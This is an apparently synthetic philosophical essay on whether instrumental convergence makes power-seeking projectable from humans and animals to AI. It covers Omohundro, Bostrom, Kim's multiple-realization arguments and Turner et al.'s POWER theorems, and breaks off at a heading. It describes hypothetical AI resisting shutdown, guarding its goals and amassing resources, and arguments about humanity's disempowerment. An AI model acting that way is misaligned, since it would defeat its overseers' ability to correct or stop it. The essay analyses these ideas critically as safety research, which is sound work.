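# Whether instrumental convergence gives power-seeking a common cause in humans, other organisms and AI

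## The argument from instrumental convergence to similar behaviour in humans and AI

Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same few means serve a wide range of goals. Whatever an agent wants, it will usually do better if it survives, has resources and can choose among many courses of action, so agents with very different aims may all seek these things. Writers on AI safety have mostly used the claim to predict the behaviour of advanced AI systems. It also bears on whether observations of people and animals can serve as evidence about AI. People compete for money and office, and many other animals compete for food, territory and rank, but engineers produce AI systems from different materials and by a different process.

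An inference from people to AI might rest on the means that both need to reach their goals, even if the goals are very different. The obvious reason to doubt such an inference is that an AI system's motives may be nothing like ours. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) warned against reading human motives into machines. He borrowed an illustration from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who described pulp science-fiction covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress, as though a creature with a separate evolutionary history would be attracted to the same women as the artist. An AI system could be stranger than the alien, which evolved and so probably has motives to do with food, injury or offspring. The AI system's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach. On this view, resemblance gives no ground for an inference from people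 to AI. Bostrom nevertheless thought that some of an AI system's behaviour would be predictable, because a system with a bizarre goal would still need means to reach it.

### Kinds, mechanisms and goals

Projection is inferring that what is true of observed members of a kind is also true of unobserved ones. Someone who finds that several pieces of copper conduct electricity expects the next piece to conduct it too. This inference doesn't work for every grouping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry contrasts copper with the men in a room. If one of them is a third son, nobody concludes that the others are too. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science similarly contrasts dogs with "round and green things". What we learn about a few dogs tends to be true of other dogs, because dogs share a cluster of causally linked properties. Granny Smith apples and some tennis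 balls share only their shape and colour. The worry about projecting from people to AI systems is that "things that seek power" might be a grouping like "round and green things".

A realizer is the underlying mechanism that produces a trait in a given system. In the most common mousetrap, the realizer is a spring and a metal bar, but a cage with a falling door or a board with glue on it also catches mice. When relevantly different realizers produce the same trait, philosophers call this multiple realization. Memory may be a natural example, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, since humans remember with the hippocampus and bees with a quite different structure, the mushroom bodies, and a silicon chip might one day do the same job.

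If the mechanisms differ, these cases must share something else to count as one trait. The usual candidate is a causal profile, meaning what causes a trait and what the trait causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* entry uses the example of pain. Tissue damage causes pain, which causes a desire for relief and behaviour such as crying out or nursing the wound. Functionalists, the philosophers who classify mental states by their causes and effects, count any state with that profile as pain, whatever its mechanism.

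A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means to something else. A parent may have their children's happiness as a final goal. Filing a tax return is an instrumental goal for almost everyone, and Bostrom uses it as an everyday example of convergence. People with many different final goals file because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with most of those goals.

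### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The computer scientist Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. If the robot is turned off, it plays no chess, an outcome that scores very badly against its goal. A robot that picks the highest-scoring action will therefore resist being turned off. This reasoning doesn't assume that the robot feels fear or has a survival instinct. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the argument to a single conditional about chess and being turned off. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) makes a parallel argument about resources. The robot would benefit from more computing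 power, and from money for chess books and tutors, so it would have a reason to acquire both.

Omohundro also compared these tendencies directly with human and animal drives, and said that a system's internal design makes no difference. In the *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), given in 2008, Omohundro described neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms as "all subject to the same kinds of pressures." The talk also gives a reason to expect real agents to behave somewhat like the ideal one. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles for ever, spending time and fuel without ending up better off by their own standards. Rivals can exploit such preferences. In markets the exploited party loses money, and in nature selection tends to remove the behaviour, so both economics and evolution push agents towards pursuing their goals consistently.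 Omohundro expected a self-improving AI system to go further, since it could look for weaknesses in itself that no competitor had yet found.

Bostrom gave the idea its best-known formulation. He calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it makes an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across many different final goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such values. He lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. For example, he argues that an agent is more likely to act for its present goals in the future if it still has them then, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them.

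Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist, whereas people file taxes without having a drive to do so. Bostrom also qualified the list of instrumental goals more than popular accounts do. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own. An agent without efficient technology for gathering resources may find that getting more of them isn't worth the effort. Rivals complicate the analysis further, in ways that Bostrom did not claim to have worked out.

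Power is not on the list, but Tarsney (2025) notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that most of the proposed goals fall under the concept, even though it plays little explicit role in either Omohundro's paper or Bostrom's. An agent loses all power to pursue its goals if it stops existing, and resources and information add to that power. Power-seeking in this broad sense means choosing what increases or protects the ability to bring about outcomes. It includes behaviour that people wouldn't ordinarily call power-seeking, such as saving money or staying out of prison.

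### Useful, pursued, and pursued to a catastrophic degree

In his definition, Bostrom claims that having certain things would help with many goals, "implying" that many agents will pursue them. The philosopher Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that this inference is a bad one. Being a billionaire might well help with Gallow's goals, but Gallow is not at all likely to try to become one, since the wealth is worth less to Gallow than the time it would take to get, and the attempt might fail anyway. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what the pursuit would require, how likely it is to succeed and what the alternatives are, and the claim about usefulness covers none of these.

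The claim that power is useful can also be made true by definition, but then it can't predict much. If "power" means the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, then of course power is useful, but, as Gallow remarks, so are birthday candles that one can have without giving anything up.

Some people reply that acquiring power would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligent agent than for a human, so such an agent would pursue power whenever it was useful. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent does not want, so assuming that the downsides are small means assuming something about the agent's desires. This seems right about downsides such as harm to others, which only some agents mind. It is less convincing about the risk of failure, which greater skill reduces for almost any goal.

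Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, similarly distinguishes between a means being useful to an agent and the agent pursuing it. Money would further many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because Thorstad also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Agents usually have several goals at once, and a means that serves one may conflict with another.

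Thorstad sets out a third, much stronger claim that a wide range of agents would pursue some of these things so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Arguments that AI threatens human survival depend on this claim. Thorstad thinks the leading defences of instrumental convergence fail to establish it.

An argument from humans and other organisms to AI needs only the claim about pursuit. A claim about what would be useful is too weak, because the inference is from behaviour to behaviour. A claim about catastrophic pursuit is stronger than the argument requires, and stronger than the human evidence seems able to support. Most people pursue money, but few rob banks, and hardly any seek total and permanent control over humanity, which most people find unappealing. Projecting from people to AI systems therefore gives power-seeking of the common, limited sort.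 Concluding that AI systems would seek power catastrophically would take further premises about what else they value and what they are able to do.

### The argument in six steps

With those distinctions in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Power-seeking has different realizers in humans, other organisms and AI systems.
2. A kind whose members have different realizers supports projection only if some shared factor explains why its members behave as they do.
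3. Option structure is such a factor, because it acts on anything that selects means to goals.
4. Option structure explains the power-seeking that we observe in humans and other organisms.
5. AI systems meet the same conditions: they select means to goals, and their choices have the same sort of option structure.
6. So the power-seeking that we observe in humans and other organisms is evidence about AI systems.

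The difficulty comes from premises (1) and (2) together. If a brain produces a behaviour in one case and a trained network produces it in another, it is unclear why a discovery about the brain should carry over to the network. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim pressed this worry with the example of jade, a single name for two different minerals. Premise (2) is the condition for answering him, as mousetraps illustrate. Suppose tests on spring traps show that bait improves the catch and that rust stops the traps from working. The finding about bait probably holds for cages and glue boards too, because the appetites of mice explain it, and all three devices are used on the same mice. The spring explains the finding about rust, so that finding is no evidence about glue boards. A finding about a behaviour can therefore carry over when its explanation lies in something that all the mechanisms face, rather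 than in one mechanism.

Premise (3) explains power-seeking by the structure of an agent's options rather than by the agent's mechanism. Option structure means which outcomes each available choice leaves reachable and which it permanently closes off. An employee who takes a year's leave can still come back, resign later or move abroad, while one who resigns today may have no way back. The chess robot can reach many different games while it runs, but none once someone dismantles it. If an agent chooses by comparing outcomes with its goal, and one choice leaves many outcomes reachable while another leaves few, then for most goals the best outcome is more likely to be among the many. This reasoning refers to goals, choices and outcomes, but not to neurons or silicon. Alexander Turner and colleagues have proved theorems that make it precise.

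The argument from option structure is supposed to work even where there has been no inheritance of any kind, such as between a crow and a chess robot. It is therefore different from the claim that AI systems inherit their motives from humans. Bostrom pointed out that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit its template's motives, in which case human behaviour would be evidence about the copy for a much simpler reason.

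Premise (4) brings in people and animals to provide evidence that theory alone may not. If option structure acts on everything that selects means to goals, it acts on AI systems too, and Bostrom predicts their behaviour more or less directly from reasoning about means. But agents do not always pursue what would be useful to them, and theory alone may not show that agents with limited foresight, several goals and real drawbacks to weigh will in fact seek power. Humans and other organisms are such agents. If they seek power because of the options it keeps open, then usefulness does lead to pursuit in at least some real cases. Bostrom observes, however, that people usually value their own survival for its own sake, and that they accumulate wealth largely for the sake of status, mates, friends and influence. Premise (4) therefore needs more than the fact that people and animals behave as a convergence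 theorist would expect. Option structure must explain the behaviour, whether through an individual's planning or through the process that gave the individual its wants.

Premise (5) requires two things of an AI system. First, the system must select means to goals. Tarsney's example is a language agent, in which a user states an objective in ordinary words, a language model draws up a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and adjusts it in light of the results. Second, the system must face choices in which some actions keep many outcomes within reach and others shut them off. A program that only picks between two equally final answers meets the first condition but not the second, because it has no options to protect.

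Conclusion (6) is a claim about evidence. If the premises hold, each well-understood case of power-seeking in an organism should make us somewhat more confident of finding it in an AI system that faces similar choices. We should also project from cases where organisms don't seek power. Gallow has no plans to become a billionaire, and if the reasons are the time it would take and the chance of failure, we should expect AI systems not to seek power when the drawbacks of doing so outweigh the benefits.

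## When a kind with different underlying mechanisms supports induction

Premise (2) includes the condition that a finding projects from one realizer to a different one only if the two share some factor. Philosophers have argued over this condition since the 1970s, usually with pain or belief as the example. They wanted to know whether a single science of psychology could cover people, octopuses and robots, or whether each would need its own. The answer depends on when a finding about one realizer is evidence about another.

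### Fodor on money and minds

In *Special Sciences* (1974), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that economics, psychology and similar sciences need not eventually reduce to physics. Reduction, as he described it, would require a "bridge law" pairing each economic term with a single physical term, so that each law of economics followed from a law of physics. Fodor's counterexample was Gresham's law, which says that bad money drives out good. When two coins have the same face value but one contains more silver, people keep that one and spend the other. If the law is true, it applies to monetary exchanges in general, whether they involve strings of shell beads, dollar bills or signing a cheque. A physical description that covered all of these exchanges would be a long list of unlike things joined by "or". Fodor thought it would take an accident on a cosmic scale for that list to match a category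 in the laws of physics.

He also explained how a law could hold of such a mixed group. Suppose it is a law that S1 causes S2. Each case of S1 is also a case of one of several physical conditions, and a separate physical law links each of these conditions to a physical condition that counts as S2. If some condition that counts as S1 has no such link, the law has an exception, and physics explains it. Fodor counted this in favour of his account, because the laws of psychology and economics do have exceptions. An economist could remove the exceptions by treating every currency as a separate kind, but could then no longer generalise about money. Fodor expected psychology to be similar, since machines without neurons might satisfy psychological descriptions too.

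So laws about mixed kinds are possible. But unless there is a reason why the different mechanisms produce the same result, nobody can tell whether an unexamined mechanism will follow the law. Fodor remarked only that any two things, however physically different, share indefinitely many properties, and asked why some of these shouldn't appear in laws.

### Kim's argument from jade

*Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (Kim 1992) discusses the generalization that jade is green. The name covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different molecular structures. Suppose that millions of jade samples have all been green, but that every one turns out to have been jadeite. Each sample was a green piece of jade, which should confirm that jade is green, yet the samples are excellent evidence that jadeite is green but no evidence about nephrite. Kim concludes that the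 generalization is really two, one about each mineral, and that the samples support only the one about jadeite.

He blamed the hidden "or". If evidence about one side of an "or" always counted as evidence about the other, people could confirm almost anything with little relevant evidence. The philosopher Ned Block's *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (1996) illustrates this with 50,000 arthritis patients who all improve on ibuprofen. Every one of them has "arthritis or lupus". If their records confirmed that ibuprofen helps people who have arthritis or lupus, the records would also support the claim that it helps people with lupus, though no lupus patient took it.

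Kim argued that an "or" in the description of a kind causes trouble for induction only when it joins things that aren't similar in the ways that matter. This was his answer to the objection that any kind can be described with an "or". Every emerald is either African or non-African, for example, but nobody thinks this stops us from generalizing about emeralds. Kim's explanation was that African and non-African emeralds resemble each other in the ways that matter.

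Kim then supposed that pain has one realizer in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians. If pain is whatever state has the right causes and effects, as functionalists hold, then being in pain is having the human state or the reptile state or the Martian state, and a more abstract name doesn't remove the "or". Suppose psychologists confirm that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. Functionalists themselves accept that psychological regularities hold because of what happens in the realizers, so this one holds in people because of how the human brain is wired. Since Martians are wired differently, the human result gives no reason to expect the same effect in them.

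Kim supported this with a principle he called causal inheritance, which holds that an instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the state that realizes it. If scientists sort things into kinds by their causal powers, then pains with different realizers belong to different kinds. Fodor's followers therefore face a dilemma. If the list of pain's realizers is a proper scientific kind, pain may reduce to physics after all. If it isn't, then neither is pain, and there can be no general science of it. Kim favoured the second conclusion and expected separate theories of human, reptile and Martian pain. By the same reasoning, power-seeking in people and power-seeking in AI systems would need separate theories, and evidence for one theory wouldn't support the other.

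The weak point is the step from different wiring to no shared explanation. Brandon Towl argues that Kim tacitly assumes a kind can support induction only if an internal physical property defines it. An example Block takes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam gives a reason to doubt this. A rigid round peg an inch across won't go through a square hole whose diagonal is an inch. Someone who sees a wooden peg get stuck can predict that a steel or glass peg will too, because the shapes of the peg and the hole explain the result. But to predict whether the peg will shatter when hit, we need to know its material. Block admits that the explanation in this example is mostly geometry, so it hardly calls for experiment. One could say the same of option structure, much of which is mathematics.

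### Why different realizers might behave alike

Fodor's 1997 answer to Kim, as Block reports it, was that jade is the wrong comparison for pain because jade is a closed list. Only jadeite and nephrite can be jade, and glass altered to look and feel like jade would still be glass. Pain is an open list, so anything with the right causes and effects would count as pain, including states of silicon machines that nobody has built.

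The distinction is real, but Block thought it strengthened Kim's argument, and he seems to be right. If we can learn nothing about one other mineral from jadeite, it is even harder to see how we could learn about an unlimited range of possible devices from human pains. Fodor did not explain why the devices should agree. He wrote that "only God gets to decide whether there are laws about pains". In *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, the philosopher Barry Loewer quotes the remark and argues that Fodor's view is "immensely implausible" if taken as a claim about the world rather than about our knowledge of it.

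Block did give a reason to expect agreement, which he called the Disney Principle. Teacups think and talk in Disney films, but a real teacup doesn't have enough structure to do either. Laws of nature limit how something that meets a given description can be made, so things that meet it will be alike in some respects. Block guessed, for example, that nothing made entirely of liquid or gas could think.

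Selection, learning and deliberate design also tend to make things similar. Pens work on several different principles, but the next pen you pick up probably won't dissolve in its own ink, because designers make sure of it. On their own, these forces produce rather shallow similarities, and there are no deep laws of pens. Block thinks deeper similarities arise when natural constraints leave selection or design few options, as they do when the function is complicated.

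Block therefore divided the properties of a multiply realized kind into D properties and realization properties. D properties come from selection, learning or design within natural limits, and he expected them to project from one realizer to another. Realization properties are peculiarities of a particular mechanism. In the Second World War, for example, US Air Force dentists noticed that pilots in unpressurised planes felt the pain of old dental work again when their sinuses expanded. Some people who have lost a hand feel the missing hand when something touches their cheek, because the parts of the cortex that serve the hand and the cheek lie side by side. We have little reason to expect either effect in a creature with a different nervous system.

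Block's main example of a D property is a result from the psychologist Roger Shepard. If you like a new kind of fruit, you will probably reach for another that resembles it. Shepard found that the probability of treating two things alike falls off exponentially with the distance between them in an abstract psychological space. The curve fits data on how pigeons perceive colours and how people perceive Morse code. Shepard also showed that a good engineer would build the same curve into a creature, given some simple assumptions about its environment and needs. Block expected to find it in the next evolved creature tested, and even in an intelligent machine. Pigeons and people have a common ancestor, so the data alone can't rule out that both inherited the curve. The engineering argument extends the prediction to machines. It resembles the argument from option structure, which also starts from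 the problem that an agent faces.

Block concluded that being a kind is a matter of degree and depends on which property we want to project. Perception, for example, is a good kind for studying generalization curves but a poor one for studying phantom hands. He thought that finding green jadeite slightly supports the claim that nephrite is green, because there must be limits on how a stone that looks like jade can be made. He did not claim to know how strong such limits are for minds, so he said we don't know how far Kim is wrong. He also warned that stories about selection are easy to invent. For example, one could suggest that pain distracts us so that we attend to an injury, and therefore expect it to distract any evolved creature. But a woman with a sprained ankle and a bear behind her would do better to attend to the bear than to her ankle.

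David Papineau and Graham Macdonald argued that selection can explain why quite different mechanisms all lead from the same sort of input to the same sort of output. This is no coincidence if natural selection, or learning by trial and error, kept each mechanism because it produced that output. Ruth Millikan (1999), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, agreed that this explains how different mechanisms come to serve the same function, but denied that it makes the function a basis for further inductions. Fish, penguins, alligators and otters swim with very similar motions, using different bones and muscles. Selection for swimming may explain the similar motions, but it gives no reason to think that a penguin resembles an alligator in any other way.

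On Millikan's account, the members of most kinds outside physics and chemistry are alike because they were copied from one another or from the same model, or because the same historical environment shaped them. Her example is the 1969 Plymouth Valiant. If the fenders on a few of these cars rust out well before the bodies do, the same will probably happen to the rest, because the factory built them all from one plan. Marion Godman similarly argues in *The Special Science Dilemma and How Culture Solves It* that religions and ideologies have several projectable properties in common because people pass them on by social learning. An intelligent robot would have no such link with us unless its designers copied the design from humans. Millikan concluded that human psychology and robot psychology must be separate sciences, even if they share a formal structure. Economists' models of bargaining also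 apply to the evolution of animal behaviour, she noted, but we can't generalize from observations of one to the other on that basis.

This is a serious objection to the argument about power-seeking, which has to work without any copying. It is strongest when we know only that two things have the same function, but sometimes we know more. Water resists a blunt body more than a tapered one, so someone who understands why a penguin is streamlined can expect a fast submarine to be streamlined too, even though neither was copied from the other. Millikan granted that unrelated species in similar niches often share features, presumably for good reason, but she treated these as occasional illuminating comparisons and pointed out that frogs don't swim underwater the way fish do. Her example shows that when a problem has several good solutions, knowing how one thing solves it is only weak evidence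 of how another does. In the bargaining case, observations of people could still be useful to a biologist if they tested an assumption that the model also uses for animals, such as that bargainers with limited foresight end up near the predicted result.

### How often realizers really differ

Lawrence Shapiro doubted in 2000 that many kinds have different realizers. His example, which *Functional Kinds in the Special Sciences* (2020) discusses, was corkscrews. A winged corkscrew and a waiter's corkscrew pull corks in different ways. If that difference matters to how they do the job, they have different causal powers and are two kinds of thing rather than one kind with two realizers. If two corkscrews differ only in colour, the difference doesn't matter to the job and there is only one realizer.

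Shapiro accepted that functional categories would then play no part in empirical laws. He wrote that we can say nothing more about eyes in general than that their function is to see (quoted in Rosenberg 2001, *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*). He still thought the category useful, because comparing different eyes helps biologists find out which features matter for seeing. But the dilemma assumes that two things either belong to the same kind or don't. If Block is right that this varies with the property, the two corkscrews can belong to the same kind for findings about how dry corks crumble and to different kinds for findings about hinges.

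Thomas Polger and Shapiro developed these doubts in a 2016 book and summarised them in *On Multiple Realization* (2017), on the Blog of the APA. Two watches are not different realizers merely because one has a slightly longer minute hand, because that difference isn't relevant enough. They concede that it is hard to say what makes a difference relevant, but insist that anyone who uses multiple realization to reject the identity of mind and brain must explain what does. Research practice gives the sceptics some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that neuroscientists study the visual system of macaques to learn about human vision, which would make little sense if the two species used unrelated mechanisms.

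If the sceptics are right about animals, premise (1) is false of some pairs of species. That would make it easier to project from monkeys to people, but would make monkeys less useful to the argument about AI. A monkey and a person may both compete for rank because they inherited similar brains, and if so, they are closer to one observation than to two. Species that came to seek power independently would be better evidence for a factor that acts on all realizers.

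Rosenberg replied to Shapiro that natural selection makes differences between realizers almost inevitable. Selection acts on a structure's effects, so if two structures keep their owners alive about equally well, both may spread. Competition adds to the variety, because each new trait in one lineage changes the problem its rivals have to solve. Rosenberg's example is the gene. Biologists who believed that all genes consist of DNA had to revise the claim when they discovered retroviruses, whose genes are RNA. Rosenberg argued that prions, the proteins behind mad cow disease, are another exception because they pass on their shape without any nucleic acid. He expected the mechanisms of cognition to be even more varied.

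This reply supports premise (1), but it also limits what anyone can infer from selection. If selection is blind to structure, a history of selection gives us reason to expect the same effect in each realizer but hardly any reason to expect the same mechanism. Kim's argument is then right about generalizations that depend on mechanism, but it doesn't apply to those that have another explanation. Rosenberg quotes an example from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who explains why genes on different chromosomes assort independently. In any process where items come in matched pairs, the partners swap segments, and one member of each pair goes forward, which segment goes forward from one pair is independent of which goes forward from another. Chromosomes go through a process of this form when cells divide to make eggs and sperm. The explanation would hold whatever genes consisted of, but it doesn't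 cover how often genes mutate, which does depend on what they consist of.

### What projects from one eye to another

A human eye has a single lens that focuses an image on the retina. A fly's compound eye has many small units, each with its own lens and facing a slightly different direction. A digital camera has a lens and a silicon sensor. A biologist who had studied only human eyes could predict some features of the other two.

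She could expect something transparent at the front. As Block explains, an eye has to bring light to a sensitive surface without losing too much of the information in it, and only some materials let enough light through. She could also expect very small lenses to give poor detail, because light spreads out when it passes through a small opening (diffraction), which limits sharpness whatever lies behind the opening. Both predictions depend on the behaviour of light, which is the same for all three devices.

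In the human eye, nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a patch with no light-sensitive cells, which creates a blind spot. An octopus eye also has a single lens, but it evolved separately and its nerve fibres leave from behind the retina, so it has no blind spot. The human blind spot results from the way vertebrate eyes develop, so finding one in a human is evidence that horses have one too, but not that octopuses or cameras do.

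Light-sensitive proteins are easier to misjudge. Human and fly eyes both use opsins, a family of proteins inherited from a common ancestor. If the biologist found opsins in every animal eye she examined, she might infer that nothing can see without them. She would be wrong, because a camera works without opsins. The animals she examined all have opsins because of common descent, which gives her no reason to expect them in a camera.

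Lenses are an intermediate case. Rosenberg reports that Shapiro treated the lens as the feature that different image-forming eyes might share. To form an image, a device has to keep light from different directions apart. A lens does this very well, but the nautilus, a relative of the octopus, does it with a pinhole. The behaviour of light therefore strongly supports the prediction that the next image-forming eye will separate light by direction, but gives weaker support to the prediction that it will have a lens.

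### A test for projection

These cases suggest a test with three parts for anyone who wants to project a finding from one realizer to another.

1. *Name the shared factor.* It has to be a cause of the behaviour, such as the way light spreads through a small opening. Millikan's objection shows that it isn't enough to say that two things have the same function. For power-seeking, the proposed factor is option structure.
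2. *Show that the factor acts in each realizer.* This includes the one that we want to learn about, and it means ruling out descent or copying as the better explanation of what we have observed. There is a danger here, known as the extrapolator's circle, that we will have to learn so much about AI systems to complete this step that we no longer need the evidence from people.
3. *Project only the properties that the factor explains.* How confident we should be depends on how many other ways there are of dealing with the same factor, as the pinhole eye shows.

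Suppose people save money partly because savings leave them more choices later, and some AI system faces a decision of the same form. If the system also selects means to its goals, the human behaviour is some evidence that it will prefer the action that leaves more choices open. People may also enjoy outranking their neighbours. If that enjoyment comes from the evolutionary history of primate brains, and option structure doesn't help explain it, then, like the blind spot, its presence in people is no reason to expect it in a machine that didn't copy it from us.

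## The theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power

If option structure explains why very different agents seek power, it should favour power for most goals an agent could have. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved that it does in certain environments in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). The results below come from the paper's 2021 version, which covers any reward function. Earlier versions assumed that each state's reward was drawn independently from the same distribution. The theorems describe optimal behaviour in a simplified world, so they don't settle how any actual person, animal or AI system behaves.

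### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that makes choices over time. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a policy specifies what the agent does in each state. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the player moves through a maze and tries to avoid ghosts. The state is everything on the screen, the actions are the directions in which the player can move, and the usual reward is points.

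The discount rate, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. The agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γ to the power t. If γ is 0.5, a reward on the next step counts half as much as one now, and a reward on the step after that counts a quarter as much. If γ is close to 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present.

Turner and colleagues illustrate their results with a small environment of eight states, which we can picture as a building. From the start, the agent can go left, go right or shut down, and it can never return to the start. Shutdown is permanent. The left hall leads to rooms L1 and L2. The agent can stay in L1 indefinitely, but from L2 it can only move back to L1. The right hall leads to rooms R1 and R2, and the agent can stay in either room or move between them. The only difference between the two sides is that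 the agent can stay in R2 but not in L2.

A visit distribution records how often a policy takes the agent to each state, with later visits discounted. Suppose the agent starts in L1 and γ is 0.5. If it stays there forever, its discounted visits to L1 are 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which adds up to 2. If it alternates between the rooms, it makes 4/3 discounted visits to L1 and 2/3 to L2. To find a policy's value, we multiply the discounted visits to each state by that state's reward and add the results. With a reward of 0.3 in L1 and 0.9 in L2, staying is worth 0.6 and alternating is worth 1. The optimal value of a state is the value of the best policy from that state, which is 1 for L1 here.

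An agent's options in a state are the visit distributions it can achieve from there. An agent in shutdown has one option, an agent in L1 has two (stay or alternate with L2), and an agent in R1 has three (stay, alternate with R2, or move to R2 and stay). The theorems only need to count options that are the single best one for some reward function. Alternating between L1 and L2 counts because an agent that prefers L2 has no way to stay there, but alternating between R1 and R2 can't beat staying in the better room.

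### How POWER measures control over the future

Turner and colleagues start from the philosophical idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. A state's optimal value measures how well an agent that starts there can achieve one goal. Averaging over many reward functions measures how well it can achieve goals in general. POWER is this average with two adjustments:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

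Here s is the state, V\*(s, γ) is its optimal value for a reward function R, and the average is over some distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't control. The discount weights on future steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step. The unscaled total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

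Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent in shutdown gets the same reward on every step whatever it does. That reward is 1/2 on average, so the POWER of shutdown is 1/2.

An agent in R1 can spend every future step in whichever right-hand room has the higher reward. On average, the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 2/3, so the POWER of R1 is 2/3. Like the POWER of shutdown, this doesn't depend on γ.

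An agent that starts in L1 can be in the better left-hand room on steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, when its average reward is 2/3. On steps 2, 4, 6 and so on, it will be in L1 whichever room is better, because it can't stay in L2, and its average reward is 1/2. Each even step counts γ times as much as the odd step before it, so the POWER of L1 is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). When γ is 0.5, this is (2/3 + 1/4)/1.5, or 11/18, which is about 0.61. L1 therefore has more POWER than shutdown and less than R1.

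An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. Power-seeking is therefore a comparison between actions, and there is no threshold above which an action counts as power-seeking in itself. It also means an agent can seek POWER on one step and give it up on the next.

These POWER values depend on the distribution of reward functions. If the only reward function in the distribution gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else, shutdown has the most POWER of any state in the building. A sceptic could object that R1 has more POWER than shutdown only because someone chose a convenient distribution. Turner and colleagues needed a result that doesn't depend on that choice.

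### Copies, orbits and the meaning of "most"

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" compares each reward function with the others in its orbit, which is the set of all reward functions made by reassigning its rewards among the states. In an environment with eight states, a function that gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to every other state has an orbit of eight members, one for each state that could get the 1. If all eight rewards are different, the orbit has 40,320 members. Every reward function belongs to exactly one orbit. A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, which contains every distribution made by reassigning the rewards in all its functions in the same way.

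When Turner and colleagues write that right is better than left for "most" reward functions, they mean that in every orbit, at least as many members favour right over left as favour left over right, ignoring those that favour neither. They compare this to a vote in each orbit that right can't lose.

The counts can tie, however. In the orbit whose members each give a reward of 1 to a single state, going left is optimal for the three members that reward the left hall, L1 or L2. Going right is optimal for another three. Shutdown is optimal for one, and all choices are equally good for the one that rewards only the start. So "most" is weaker here than in ordinary English, because it allows ties. It is also stronger in one way, because it holds for every orbit, not just for the total over all reward functions.

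One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping pairs of states turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger one. In the building, if we swap L1 with R1 and L2 with R2, staying in L1 becomes staying in R1, and alternating between the left-hand rooms becomes alternating between the right-hand rooms. An agent in R1 can do both, so the options at R1 contain a copy of the options at L1. The reverse is false, because moving to R2 and staying there has no counterpart on the left.

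The match has to be exact, so the copied option must visit the exchanged states equally often and at the same times. Having more options on one side isn't enough.

### The swapping argument

Suppose that some reward function makes going left better than going right. Now give each left-hand state the reward of its right-hand counterpart and vice versa, including the two halls. Going right must now be better, for two reasons:

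- Every option on the left has a copy on the right, which now collects the rewards that the original used to collect. So right is now worth at least as much as left was before the swap.
- Every option on the left now collects what its copy on the right used to collect. So left is now worth at most as much as right was before the swap.

Since going left was worth more than going right before the swap, going right is worth more after it. For example, suppose γ is 0.5, L2 has a reward of 1 and every other state has a reward of 0. Going left is worth 1/3 and going right is worth 0. After the swap, R2 has the reward of 1, so going left is worth 0 and going right is worth 1/2, because the agent can stay in R2.

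Each reward function that favours left therefore has a partner in the same orbit that favours right. No two of these functions share a partner, because repeating the swap turns each partner back into the original function. So at least as many members of the orbit favour right as favour left.

The pairing doesn't work in the other direction. Suppose R2 has a reward of 1, L2 has 0.9 and everything else has 0. Going right is worth 0.5 and going left is worth 0.3. After the swap, L2 has the higher reward, but going left is worth only 1/3 and going right is worth 0.45. Going right is worth more under both reward functions in this pair, so right has a strict majority in their orbit.

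Proposition 6.6 uses this argument to compare the POWER of two states. If the options at one state contain a copy of the options at another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions of reward functions, whatever γ is. The copy only needs to include the options that are uniquely best for some reward function. The same chain of inequalities applies to POWER because POWER is an average of optimal values.

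Proposition 6.9 compares two actions in the same state. Suppose the options after going right contain a copy of the options after going left. Then going right tends to seek more POWER if the agent can't return to the starting state after going left. Going right tends to be optimal more often if the agent can reach the states on either side only by choosing left or right at the start. Without this second condition, a third action might also lead into the left-hand rooms. The swap would then change that action's value and might make it better than going right. The building meets both conditions.

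### Average reward and shutdown

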